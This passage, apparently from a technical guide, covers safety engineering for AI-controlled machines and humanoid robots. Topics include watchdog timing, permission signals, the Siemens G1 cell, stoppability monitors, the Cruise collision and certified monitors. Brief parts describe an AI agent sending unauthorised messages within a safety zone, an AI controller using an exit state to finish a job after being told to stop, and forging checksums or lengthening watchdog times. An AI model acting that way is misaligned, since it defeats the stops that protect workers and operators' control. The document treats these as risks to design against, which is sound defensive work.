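These rates cover only the messages. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International points out that adding the protocol to an ordinary device does not make it a safety device, because the protocol does not detect errors inside the device. In the humanoid work cell, the receiver is a program on the robot's ordinary computer, which also runs the balancing policy. The robot stopped in trials when the engineers cut the connection, but they do not claim that this end of the link is certified.

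A communication error normally latches like any other stop, so the machine does not restart by itself when the network comes back.

### Choosing the watchdog time

The worst moment for the network to fail is just after a "clear" message has arrived. The packer may reach in a millisecond later, but the drives keep running until the watchdog timer runs out. In the humanoid cell, the radio link normally takes 30 to 39 milliseconds, and the watchdog time is up to 192 milliseconds. In that time, a machine moving at 1.5 metres per second covers

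1.5 × 0.192 = 0.29 metres

and it only then begins to brake.

To find the total response time, designers add up each part's longest normal delay. They then allow for one part failing at that moment by adding the largest difference between any part's watchdog time and its normal delay. In the humanoid cell, the parts before the radio link take up to 61 milliseconds and the link normally takes up to 39, for a total of 100. If the radio link, with its watchdog time of 192 milliseconds, has the largest difference, it adds 192 − 39 = 153 milliseconds, which brings the total to 253.

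On the packing bench, the light curtain had to be 608 millimetres from the hazard for a stopping time of 0.3 seconds. Replacing a cable in its stop path with this radio link would add as much as 0.192 seconds, increasing the required distance to 1,600 × 0.492 + 128 = 915 millimetres.

A shorter watchdog time reduces these distances but turns more harmless delays into stops. Suppose that a message should arrive every 40 milliseconds and that the radio link loses one in 1,000 at random:

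| Watchdog time | Distance at 1.5 m/s | Losses in a row that stop the machine | False stops per eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ms | 0.09 m | 1 | 720 |
| 100 ms | 0.15 m | 2 | 0.7 |
| 140 ms | 0.21 m | 3 | 0.0007 |
| 192 ms | 0.29 m | 4 | 0.0000007 |

The loss rate is invented, and the last rows are too optimistic for a real factory because radio losses often come in bursts. A forklift that blocks the signal for a quarter of a second would stop the machine at any of these settings. The engineers who built the humanoid cell have not yet measured its false stops. They kept the robot within range of a single access point because switching between access points adds delay and would have required a longer watchdog time.

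PROFIBUS & PROFINET International warns that false stops also tempt staff to bypass the safety function. If floor space allows, moving the light curtain back is therefore better than choosing a watchdog time that the radio link can barely meet.

Mobile machines often must rely on radio unless they carry all their safety sensors themselves. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe* lists driverless vehicles, cranes, ropeways and amusement rides among the uses of its wireless safety messages.

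### Stop commands and permission signals

NVIDIA's *Using the Power of AI to Make Factories Safer* describes a wireless stop that depends on a learned model. A fixed camera watches the area around a mobile machine, and a vision model on a separate computer detects approaching workers. If a worker enters the outer zone, the computer switches on a visible alarm. If the worker enters the inner zone, the computer sends a command over Wi-Fi to a device in the machine, which activates the emergency stop.

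NVIDIA does not say what the machine does when the Wi-Fi connection fails. If the device acts only on a stop command, the stop depends on the network, and a worker could walk up to a moving machine during an outage. If the device also acts when regular messages cease, losing the connection stops the machine.

A permission signal is the simplest way to stop a machine when its network fails. The machine may move only while "clear" messages keep arriving, so a failed radio or crashed computer stops it without a command. In the OPC Foundation's protocol, the receiver requests each message and restarts its watchdog timer immediately before each request. It accepts a reply only if the reply arrives before the timer expires and passes checks on its data, sender and timeliness. The receiver therefore can't accept a reply sent before its request.

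A fresh message can still contain old information. If the vision model freezes while another program on the same computer keeps sending "clear", the machine keeps moving. The designer can prevent this by letting the computer send each "clear" message only after the model has processed a new camera image.

A permission signal does not protect a worker the model fails to detect, because the "clear" messages keep arriving on time. The machine therefore still needs its light curtain.

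### When the model runs in a remote data centre

If the AI controller runs in a data centre, the connection may drop in the middle of a movement. The machine's next action then depends on the last command it received. If the command was a target position, the local motion software can finish the movement and wait. If it was a speed, the machine may keep moving at that speed. A vehicle that kept following a command of 1.5 metres per second through a three-second outage would travel 4.5 metres. If it was a torque, an arm could keep accelerating.

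Commands therefore need an expiry time, after which the local software brings the machine to a controlled stop. The model can send a short sequence of motions in advance to bridge brief interruptions, but the machine carries them out without the model reacting to anything new. The local software must also discard commands that arrive too late, or the arm might execute three seconds of outdated commands when the connection returns.

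The expiry check can be ordinary software as long as the safety functions are beside the machine and don't need the remote connection. If the check fails, the light curtain still stops the arm. If the safety logic were in the data centre too, one broken cable could remove both the AI's control and the protection against it, unless the drives stopped when the connection was lost.

Some processes can't just stop and wait. A reactor halfway through a batch may still need cooling, so a conventional controller on site has to take over. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends such fallbacks to conventional automation or manual control. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it, including CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

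The agencies advise operators to set thresholds for switching back to a system without AI, and to ask vendors whether their products can run on site without continuous access to the internet or the vendor's cloud. Some devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to function. The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they would need in an outage. A plant that plans to fall back on manual control therefore has to let its operators practise it.

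### Deliberate interference

A checksum protects against accidental errors but doesn't stop an attacker. The calculation contains no secret, so someone who knows the protocol and the connection's settings can change a 0 to a 1 and calculate a matching checksum. The probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ doesn't apply here, because the attacker doesn't rely on chance. The codename doesn't help either, because it works like an address, not a password.

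PROFIBUS & PROFINET International leaves this protection to the surrounding network. PROFIsafe devices must be inside a security zone, behind gateways with measures such as firewalls and encrypted connections. These barriers do little against an attacker who is already inside. If the AI computer is in the same zone as the safety devices, then so is anyone who takes over that computer, or an AI agent that starts sending messages it shouldn't.

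If a machine needs a permission signal to run, an attacker who blocks messages can only stop it. Forging "clear" messages or changing the settings is more dangerous. If someone raises the watchdog time from 192 milliseconds to ten seconds, the change may go unnoticed until the connection drops. A machine moving at 1.5 metres per second could then travel 15 metres before it began to brake.

A digital signature makes forgery much harder because creating one requires a secret key. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) notes that most operational technology networks have neither authentication nor encryption, and considers signing typically more important than encrypting. Encryption can add delay, which would count towards the stopping time. Signing also means that an expired certificate need not halt operations, because the receiver can still read the messages.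 This is less helpful for a permission signal, because once the certificate expires, the drives must either stop or accept messages that anyone could have forged.

In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton, or Trisis, against the safety controllers of an industrial plant. Such an attack invalidates the usual calculation of accident rates, which assumes that demands on the safety function arrive at random and don't depend on whether it has failed. An attacker can disable the safety function first and then create the dangerous situation.

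AI may make industrial control systems easier to reach. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that AI models in an isolated laboratory broke through to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to its *Cyber chief*.

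### Official advice on separating safety systems

The 2025 principles on AI come close to requiring separate safety systems but do not do so explicitly. CISA and its partners write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also prefer designs in which the operational network sends data out to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent way into the network.

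The 2026 document recommends separating control systems from safety systems so that an intruder in one can't disable the other. It covers operational technology in general and doesn't address AI, but an AI controller is part of the control system, so under the same advice it belongs outside the safety network. Both documents are advisory, whereas European machinery law has binding rules on connection failures and tampering.

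On the packing bench, the safety controller could signal the AI computer when someone interrupts the light curtain, using a data diode, a device that physically allows data to pass in only one direction. The AI computer would need only one other connection to the safety controller, its stop-request input. For changes to a critical system's program, CISA recommends requiring a second proof of identity besides the password, and notes that this is often physical access. If the safety controller accepts a new program only while someone turns a key in its cabinet, an attacker with a stolen password can't change the program remotely. But stopping the arm should never require a key or a password.

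CISA also advises that shutting down operations can be the safest response if an intruder has reached the safety network, because it may limit the damage to lost money. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) describes newer guidance from December 2026. Cutting network connections is an obvious way to contain an intruder, but it also halts every machine that stops when it loses its connection. In its earlier document, CISA warns that abrupt isolation can itself lead to safety incidents, and asks security teams to work out with operators which functions can continue and for how long.

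## Machines that are not safe when switched off

When the network fails on the packing bench, the drives lose their torque and the brakes hold the arm. Cutting the power like this is the simplest stop that doesn't depend on the AI controller. It needs no working computer, and the arm stays in place without energy, even through a weekend power cut. The stop works even if the AI's model of the room is completely wrong, because no command can move a motor that has no torque.

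Engineers call a machine fail-passive if it becomes safe when it loses power. Many machines are not:

| Machine | Effect of cutting all power | Safer response | What that response needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane with a lifting magnet | The load drops, even if the hoist brakes hold | Lower the load, then release it | Power for the magnet and the hoist |
| Vehicle at speed | It rolls on, unless its brakes apply themselves | Brake, perhaps leave the traffic lane | Brakes, steering, a view of the road |
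| Drone with four rotors | It falls | Land | Battery, rotors, flight control |
| Reactor with a heat-producing reaction | The coolant pump stops and the reaction continues | Stop the feed and keep cooling | A flow of coolant |
| Walking robot | It falls | Stand still or kneel | Working balance control |

These machines have an active safe state, which they can maintain only with power and working control. Designers can sometimes replace it with a passive one that needs neither. In a chemical plant, springs can open the coolant valve and close the feed valve when the power fails, and a tank above the reactor can supply water by gravity. A crane can use a permanent magnet that needs current only to release the load.

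A robot on two legs is harder to make safe without power because it behaves like an upside-down pendulum. If its centre of mass is 0.7 metres above the floor, a one-degree lean grows to ten degrees in about 0.8 seconds unless something corrects it. A flat battery, which is harmless for the arm on the bench, makes this robot fall, and it could fall on someone next to it.

### The Siemens humanoid cell

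In August 2026, four Siemens engineers described in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* how far conventional safety engineering can go in providing a protective stop for a walking robot. They built a work cell for a Unitree G1 humanoid, which walks between two stations along a conveyor and moves a one-inch cube. The workspace measures about 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closes off most of its edge, and a light curtain guards the open side. If someone interrupts the curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a stop message by radio.

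The light curtain, the button, the safety controller and its input module are certified components, and engineers can assess this external part of the chain with established methods. On the robot, an uncertified program receives the stop message and commands the balancing policy to bring the robot to a standstill. Nobody has established how often the program or the policy fails dangerously.

In Siemens's reference chain for an emergency stop, two contactors carry out the last step, cutting the power. The humanoid cell has no such contactors, because opening them would make the robot fall. If the balancing policy failed dangerously once in a year of continuous running, its dangerous failure rate would be 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is about 19,000 times the rate for the reference chain's detection and evaluation together, and too high even for PL a. The true rate could be far lower or higher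 than this assumed one, so the engineers claim no PL or SIL for the complete system.

The last step also means the stop is no longer independent, because the same software that makes the robot walk has to stop it. If that software freezes while the robot has one foot in the air, the robot falls even though the stop message arrives on time.

It's also unclear which stop category applies. The engineers tentatively compare the balanced halt to category 1. A robot that needs power to stay upright fits category 2 better, but that category is not allowed for an emergency stop.

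### Stopping time and separation distance

The delays before the message reaches the robot add up to at most 100 milliseconds if the radio link works normally. The program on the robot adds 5 to 20 milliseconds, and the mechanical stop then takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. The worst case is therefore about 1.1 seconds, and almost 90% of it is the robot's own movement. With a light curtain that detects objects of 30 millimetres, the separation distance is

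S = 1,600 × 1.1 + 128 = 1,888 millimetres

This distance is three times the 608 millimetres for the robot arm and longer than the short side of the workspace. If the radio link fails just as somebody walks in, the watchdog time of 192 milliseconds raises the total time to 1.27 seconds and the distance to about 2,165 millimetres.

A humanoid can also walk towards the curtain while a person approaches from the other side. The engineers limit this through the robot's waypoints and speed. If the robot still approached at half a metre per second for the full 1.1 seconds, the required distance would grow by another 550 millimetres. The formula also leaves out falls, and a toppling robot can hit anything within a distance of about its own height.

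The engineers tested the loss of communication during motion by switching off the radio access point, disconnecting an antenna, disconnecting the wired uplink and stopping the safety controller, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. According to the paper, this matches the time budget, but the watchdog time, the reception time and the longest mechanical stop add up to only 1.21 seconds. A designer who used the slowest trial instead would have to place the curtain 2,208 millimetres away.

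Twelve stops without a fall are encouraging, but they don't rule out frequent falls. A robot that fell in 22% of such stops would still have a 5% chance of getting through 12 trials without falling.

Besides the false stops, the engineers have yet to measure how the stopping distance depends on walking speed and how much packet loss the watchdog tolerates. They planned 20 to 30 trials for each of several other situations, such as someone interrupting the curtain while the robot picks up the cube, but report no separate results for these. They also have not calculated a PFH for the components in this cell. None of the planned tests makes the balancing policy fail, even though nobody can yet quantify how likely that failure is.

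### Why a stop in mid-step takes longer

With both feet on the floor, a robot can slow down quickly by shifting its weight between them. If the stop message arrives while one foot is in the air, freezing would leave the robot tipping over the other foot. It first has to put the raised foot down in a place where the leg can absorb the remaining motion. Researchers call this place the capture point. In the simplest model, which treats the robot as a single mass moving at a constant height, the capture point is ahead of the mass by

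distance = v × √(h/g)

where v is the walking speed, h the height of the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 0.7 metres and a speed of 0.8 metres per second, the foot has to land 21 centimetres ahead. At twice the speed it has to land 43 centimetres ahead, and a small robot that can't step that far needs more than one step to stop.

Braking a walking robot harder may make it fall, because an abrupt halt can disturb its balance more than the controller can correct. The separation distance therefore has to allow for the stopping time at the worst moment in the stride. The Siemens paper gives a range of 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for stopping time but doesn't break it down by foot position.

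### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), Sun, Pan and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate, at each moment, whether a G1 humanoid robot could stop safely. Three of the Siemens engineers worked on both papers.

In this approach, a fixed fallback controller brings the robot to an upright pose, with both feet on the ground and the arms in a set position. A robot state is "safely stoppable" if the controller can bring the robot from that state to this pose within a time limit, with at least a chosen probability. The robot must not fall, hit anything it shouldn't or exceed a joint limit on the way.

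Testing this on hardware would break robots, so the researchers recorded a real G1 as it took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. They loaded the recorded states into a simulator and ran the fallback from each one. In the evenly sampled recordings, which approximate stopping at a random moment in this task, the simulated fallback was unsafe from about 35% of the states. Most failures were collisions, not falls. The fallback had no information about the surroundings, so the robot's legs stayed in place but its upper body hit something as it moved into the upright pose.

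To save simulation time, the researchers took more samples from the parts of a task where the network's predictions were poor. With about 7,300 samples chosen this way, the network recognised 87.9% of the unsafe states in simulation, compared with 78.3% for a similar number of evenly spread samples. It took about 12,600 evenly spread samples to reach 89.2%.

On five new runs by the real robot, the network recognised 70.0% of the safe states and 94.1% of the unsafe ones, missing one unsafe state in 17. If every alarm triggered a stop, the robot would probably not finish its task, because 30% of the safe states set off an alarm. The correct answers again came from simulated stops, so the test does not show that the real robot can stop from the states that the network classifies as safe.

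When the researchers also raised the floor's friction in the simulator beyond the usual range, the network recognised 74.7% of unsafe states, down from 88.8%. On a floor with more grip, the robot's feet cannot slip slightly as it brakes, so it tips over their edges, and the network had not learned to predict this.

At its most cautious setting in simulation, the network recognised 99.4% of the unsafe states but only 62% of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that detection above 99% meets the requirements of SIL 2, but this doesn't follow. A 1% miss rate is at the edge of the SIL 2 band only for a function with less than one demand a year, and a SIL requires more than a low failure rate. On the real robot, the miss rate was 5.9%. The later Siemens paper more carefully describes the monitor's output as a probability that cannot serve as a certifiable guarantee.

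A monitor like this could still help by triggering the fallback early, before the robot gets into a state from which it can't stop. It could also delay a stop briefly until the robot has both feet down. But if a light curtain triggered the stop, the designer would have to add that delay to the stopping time and place the curtain further away.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Benefit | Remaining problem |
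|---|---|---|
| Passive mechanics, such as a wide base, joint brakes or a kneeling posture | The robot stays up without power, or has less far to fall | Extra weight, and no help in mid-step |
| Barriers | People stay out of reach of a fall | People and robots can't share the space |
| Speed limits | Shorter recovery steps and gentler impacts | Slower work, and the robot still falls if its balance control fails |
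| A separate, certified balance controller | The walking software no longer has to carry out its own stop | No certified example yet |

Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, has used several of these remedies. *Built for the Real World*, from Agility, reports that the third generation began with only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but communication problems could make the robot fall, so a permission signal that would have worked well for the arm on the bench created a new hazard. Agility later put a safety controller on the robot itself and added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to a controlled halt before the power goes off. This still wasn't enough to protect people nearby, and every Digit the company has deployed works behind physical barriers.

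Agility designed its fifth-generation humanoid to work safely close to people, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026). *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. A kneeling robot has less far to fall, and if it stays stable without power, a designer could cut the power with much less risk. However, the robot has to detect the person first, and its controller has to carry out the kneeling movement correctly. Agility's stated aim is also limited to people who keep a safe distance from the robot.

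Speed limits are easy to impose and worth having. Halving the robot's walking speed halves the length of its recovery step and cuts the energy of its forward motion to a quarter. As an interim measure, the Siemens engineers recommend keeping the walking speed within the range from which the robot can recover. They also recommend treating faults in the balancing policy as fall hazards that need physical protection.

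A certified balance controller would address the cause, but it's much harder to build than a certified stop. A second contactor can stop the arm by itself, but a second balance controller helps only if it takes over before the robot has leaned too far. The robot would also need a way to determine which controller is right when they disagree, and both controllers would share the motors, the battery and the legs. As a more modest next step, the Siemens engineers want to receive the stop message on safety-rated hardware on the robot, which would still leave the balancing policy uncertified.

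Until someone solves this, barriers are the best protection against a two-legged robot, because they work even if all its software fails. They have to be strong enough to withstand a falling robot, or far enough away that it can't reach them.

### When permission ends in the middle of an action

A machine may also have to stop when nothing is dangerous or broken. Suppose the supervisor cancels a job while the arm is holding a casting above a crate. If the arm stops immediately, it may hold the casting for hours, but letting go would drop it. The Siemens engineers mention a similar problem in their cell, where an interruption during handling can leave it unclear where the workpiece is.

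Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams should decide in advance how each action may end if someone withdraws permission partway through. Physical actions are not "atomic" because they can be left partly done, and stopping halfway can create risks of its own. Each stage therefore needs an approved exit state. The arm, for example, could halt immediately if its gripper is empty and descend slowly into the crate if it's holding a casting.

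Some machines already have suitable exits. Packaging machines often follow PackML, a standard set of machine states, and batch plants follow ISA-88, a standard for batch control. Valves move to fixed positions when power fails. Gill-Lakhowal advises teams to check whether these exits cover every case, because they may not cover a withdrawal of permission. A withdrawal differs from a fault or a hazard because an action can be safe but unauthorised.

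The main argument against exit states is that they let a machine keep moving after someone has told it to stop. An AI controller that chose its own exit could use it to finish the job. A conventional program should therefore carry out the exit within a fixed time. The light curtain and the emergency stop must still be able to interrupt the exit, so that it never delays a stop that protects a person.

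Gill-Lakhowal proposes testing the exits by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the machine's behaviour with the approved plan. Teams should also record who approved each exit and how quickly a withdrawal reaches the actuators. But random tests can easily miss a short dangerous stage. If the stage makes up 1% of the work cycle, a team needs 299 random withdrawals for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Adding tests at known critical moments, such as when the gripper closes, is quicker.

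### The Cruise collision

An automatic exit can also do serious harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs what followed from an investigation that Cruise commissioned:

| Time after the taxi hit her | Event |
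|---|---|
| 0 s | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the motion |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the taxi, which is already moving |
| 5.8 s | The software registers the wheel slip and begins to slow the taxi down |
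| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good |

The taxi dragged her for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software mistook the collision for a side impact and commanded the taxi to pull over out of traffic. Engineers call the intended result a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this term means only a stable stop, and the risk doesn't have to be minimal.

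The taxi had already stopped when the fallback set it moving again. The investigators found no hardware or software fault, so a check for broken components would not have helped. The choice of fallback also depended on the same object tracking that had just lost track of the pedestrian. The manoeuvre ended early because of a much simpler signal, a wheel turning faster than the vehicle was moving. Without that signal, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

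Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. It recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The new version would have kept the taxi where it was.

Koopman recommends that a vehicle not move after a collision until it has established where every pedestrian is, including anyone underneath it. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that waiting for remote staff to confirm the movement could have prevented the dragging. Critics had attacked Cruise for taxis that stood still and blocked traffic, which may be why its designers preferred to clear the road. But blocking a lane does much less harm than dragging a pedestrian, and a vehicle that has stopped after hitting someone should need a person's permission to move again.

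### ISO 25785-1

Balancing robots in factories do not yet have their own safety standard. In the proposal for one, ISO identifies gaps in the existing standards. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that need active control to stay upright. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't address robots in industrial environments.

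The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It was a working draft in June 2025. ISO now lists it as a committee draft on which consultation has begun, so it still has to pass further votes before publication. DIN lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it in Europe.

The draft covers robots with any number of legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. A second part will deal with integrating such robots into a particular application, which would cover matters such as the position of a light curtain. The draft excludes robots in homes and robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a human operator.

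In *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the news agency Xinhua, 周 and 张 (2026) write that on 3 December China's industry ministry opened a consultation on plans for mandatory standards for humanoid robots. The plans include one standard for mechanical safety and one for electrical safety, but work on them has not yet been approved.

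## Software interlocks and certified safety components

A walking robot needs software to reach a safe state, as does an arm that has to slow down near people instead of stopping. Software can therefore be part of a safety function, but much depends on how engineers developed and checked it. A software interlock is a check in ordinary software that blocks an action, with no certified claim about how often it fails. A certified safety component is a device or program that may contain the same check, such as a comparison of two numbers, but has been assessed against a safety standard and has a stated integrity level and conditions of use.

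### One speed limit in three forms

Suppose the arm on the packing bench has to follow the rule "do not exceed 250 mm/s near a person". The simplest option, adding the rule to the language model's instructions, does not ensure that the arm follows it. The language model only writes plans, and the learned policy that turns them into motion may never receive the rule. Even if it does, nothing measures whether the arm complies.

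An engineer can instead add a few lines to the robot's ordinary motion software. If a person is within one metre and the commanded speed is above 250 mm/s, the program scales the command down. This command gate always gives the same output for the same inputs, and it can be tested in an afternoon. However, it usually gets the person's position from the same camera as the policy and runs on the same computer, so the check stops working if that computer freezes.

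A safety-rated speed monitor runs on the safety controller or inside the drives. When a safety laser scanner detects someone within one metre, the monitor compares the arm's measured speed with the limit and removes the torque if the arm is too fast. The monitor doesn't slow the arm down, so the ordinary program still has to do that, or every approach would end in a stop. The arm can also exceed the limit briefly. If it accelerates at 5 m/s² and the monitor takes 50 milliseconds to react, the speed can reach

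0.25 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.5 metres per second

The designer therefore has to limit the acceleration or check that a blow at twice the speed limit is tolerable.

| | Instruction to the model | Check in ordinary software | Safety-rated monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy commands 1 m/s next to the packer | The arm moves at 1 m/s | The arm moves at 250 mm/s | The arm stops |
| The AI computer freezes while the arm moves at 1 m/s | The arm may keep moving | The arm may keep moving | The arm stops when the packer comes near |
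| Dangerous failures per hour | Unknown | Unknown | Below a stated limit, such as 10⁻⁶ for PL d |

The instruction and the software check can be used alongside the monitor. They may prevent most violations, so the monitor stops the arm less often, but only the monitor counts in the safety calculation.

### The work behind a certified monitor

The certified monitor starts from a written safety requirement. The original rule doesn't specify what distance counts as near, which part of the arm it applies to, or what happens after a violation. A usable requirement lets a tester check each part, for example: "While the scanner detects anything within one metre, the drives must remove torque within 50 milliseconds if any point on the arm or its load exceeds 250 mm/s. The function must meet PL d, and only a person may reset it."

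The developers then list how the monitor could fail. A broken encoder (the sensor that measures a joint's position) might report that a moving joint is still. A clock that runs 20% fast shortens the measuring intervals, so an arm moving at 300 mm/s appears to move at 250 mm/s. The monitor's diagnostics therefore compare two encoders and two clocks, and the monitor stops the arm if either pair disagrees. If the diagnostics catch 90% of dangerous failures in time, the rate of undetected dangerous failures falls to a tenth of the original rate. Nobody can do this calculation for an instruction to a language model, because there is no full list of the ways the model might fail to follow it.

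The manufacturer also controls changes to the program and the tools used to build it. In ordinary software, anyone with access, including an AI coding agent, can quickly change a limit from 250 to 500. In a safety controller, the change needs authorisation, alters a checksum that identifies the approved program, and requires a new test. Developers need evidence that the compiler, which translates the program into machine code, doesn't introduce errors, such as removing a correct comparison.

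Finally, an assessor who did not develop the monitor checks this work. The law requires an outside assessor only for some products. Assessment doesn't prove that the program has no errors, but a second person who checks it against a written requirement has a much better chance of finding them. The manufacturer also states the conditions of use, such as the temperature range, the permitted encoders and the service life.

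### What the certificate leaves out

A certified monitor reliably enforces its requirement even if the requirement is wrong. For example, a speed limit of 250 mm/s reduces the force of a blow from a robot arm, but the arm can still crush a hand against a crate at 50 mm/s. Preventing this requires a force limit or enough space for the hand.

The machine builder can also integrate a good monitor incorrectly. The monitor needs the arm's length to calculate the gripper's speed. If someone enters 1.2 metres and the gripper extends the reach to 1.5 metres, the gripper can move at 312 mm/s while the monitor calculates 250 mm/s. If someone wires the monitor's output to the AI computer instead of the drives, the response to a detected danger depends on an uncertified computer.

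A safety component's certificate applies only under the specified conditions of use. A laser scanner designed for indoor use, for example, may not work properly in rain or fog. The certificate also doesn't help if workers bypass the device.

A component's rating doesn't apply to the whole safety function. If a SIL 3 controller relies on a person detector with an unknown failure rate, the failure rate of the whole function is also unknown.

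### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in a 1993 investigation that became a standard case in software safety.

The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about a hundred times as strong. The beam hit a metal target on a turntable, producing X-rays that a filter then spread out. If the strong beam came on without this equipment in place, the patient received an enormous dose. The older Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, AECL, didn't carry all of them over to the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

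In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to electrons within eight seconds, while the machine was still adjusting its magnets. The software registered only part of the correction, so the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam was set for X-rays. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which did not indicate an overdose, and the operator pressed the key to proceed, giving the patient a second dose. The same thing happened to another patient there three weeks later, and both men died.

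The Therac-20's software contained the same error. Students at a radiation centre in Chicago had been triggering it for some time, but it only blew fuses, because the machine's hardware circuits kept the beam off.

Another error caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. The software added one to a counter on each pass through a setup routine and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter had eight bits, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator happened to press a button at that moment, so the software skipped the check and the beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for lining up the patient.

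AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹, but Leveson and Turner found no justification for this figure. One person had apparently written most of the software, with little documentation. AECL's eventual corrections included an independent hardware circuit to shut off the beam.

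Software can replace hardware interlocks, and certified safety controllers now do this every day. The mistake was to replace the interlocks with software that hadn't gone through the work described above. The old software had also seemed reliable partly because the interlocks hid its errors. An AI controller can seem reliable for the same reason. If a policy runs for two years behind a light curtain and nobody gets hurt, that is evidence about the policy and the curtain together, so it doesn't justify removing the curtain.

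### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI and functional safety, offers a way to sort these cases by the AI's role, in usage levels from A1 to D, and by how well existing methods can deal with the AI, in technology classes from I to III. The report presents this scheme as an example, not a binding rule.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example on the packing bench |
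|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, where automated decisions are possible | A vision model detects the packer's hand and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A model looks for early signs of contactor wear and alerts maintenance staff |
| B1 | Used only to develop a function that can make automated decisions | A language model drafts the stop program |
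| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions by the function | A language model drafts the safety controller's fault display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An AI requests extra stops that the safety calculation doesn't count |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, thanks to sufficient segregation and behaviour control | The learned policy moves the arm behind an independent light curtain |

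Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple linear formula with parameters set by hand. Existing standards are not enough for class II, but additional methods can cover what they miss. Nobody knows a suitable set of methods for class III. One product can contain components from several classes. The program libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the trained network is more likely class II or III. A policy that follows free-form instructions in a changing workshop is probably class III.

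The classes matter little at level D, where ISO/IEC apply existing safety concepts to all three classes and allow the AI to keep learning during operation. At every other level, the AI may learn only during development, and class III has no accepted solution. A designer who wants to use a large, frequently retrained policy therefore has a strong reason to aim for level D.

Whether a controller reaches that level can depend on how the designer calculated the risk. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. An AI that runs a chemical reactor fits this description if the calculation assumes the pressure reaches the trip point only once in ten years, because the designer is then relying on the AI to keep demands that rare. For the robot arm, the accident rate can't exceed the failure rate of an independent stop, however often the policy errs.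 If the designer claims no more than that, and the extra stops don't wear out the relays, level D is a reasonable classification. The same approach might work for the reactor if its designer assumed frequent demands and built a more dependable trip.

### Sufficient segregation

Level D also requires a barrier between the AI and the safety function. ISO/IEC mention a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into separate virtual machines. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes such a design on a single chip. One virtual machine runs the neural networks under an ordinary operating system, which the researchers treat as untrustworthy. The other controls the sensors and motors and runs the safety monitor and a simple backup controller. The hypervisor gives each machine its own processors and memory areas, divides the cache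 between them, and reserves memory bandwidth so that the networks can't slow down the safety program.

The researchers tested the design on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, and report that the backup coped with the AI's unsafe behaviour. Three of them work for Accelerat, the company that makes the hypervisor. The team used a single chip because separate computers add weight and need space and power that a small robot may not have.

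If the AI policy and the safety function run in separate virtual machines, a hypervisor can stop a runaway policy from overwriting the protective distance. But both virtual machines still share one chip, and a fault in the hypervisor could affect both at once. Because the safety function depends on the hypervisor, the hypervisor needs the same level of assurance. The packing bench has room for a second computer, so its designer has little reason to run both on one chip.

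### AI that detects people

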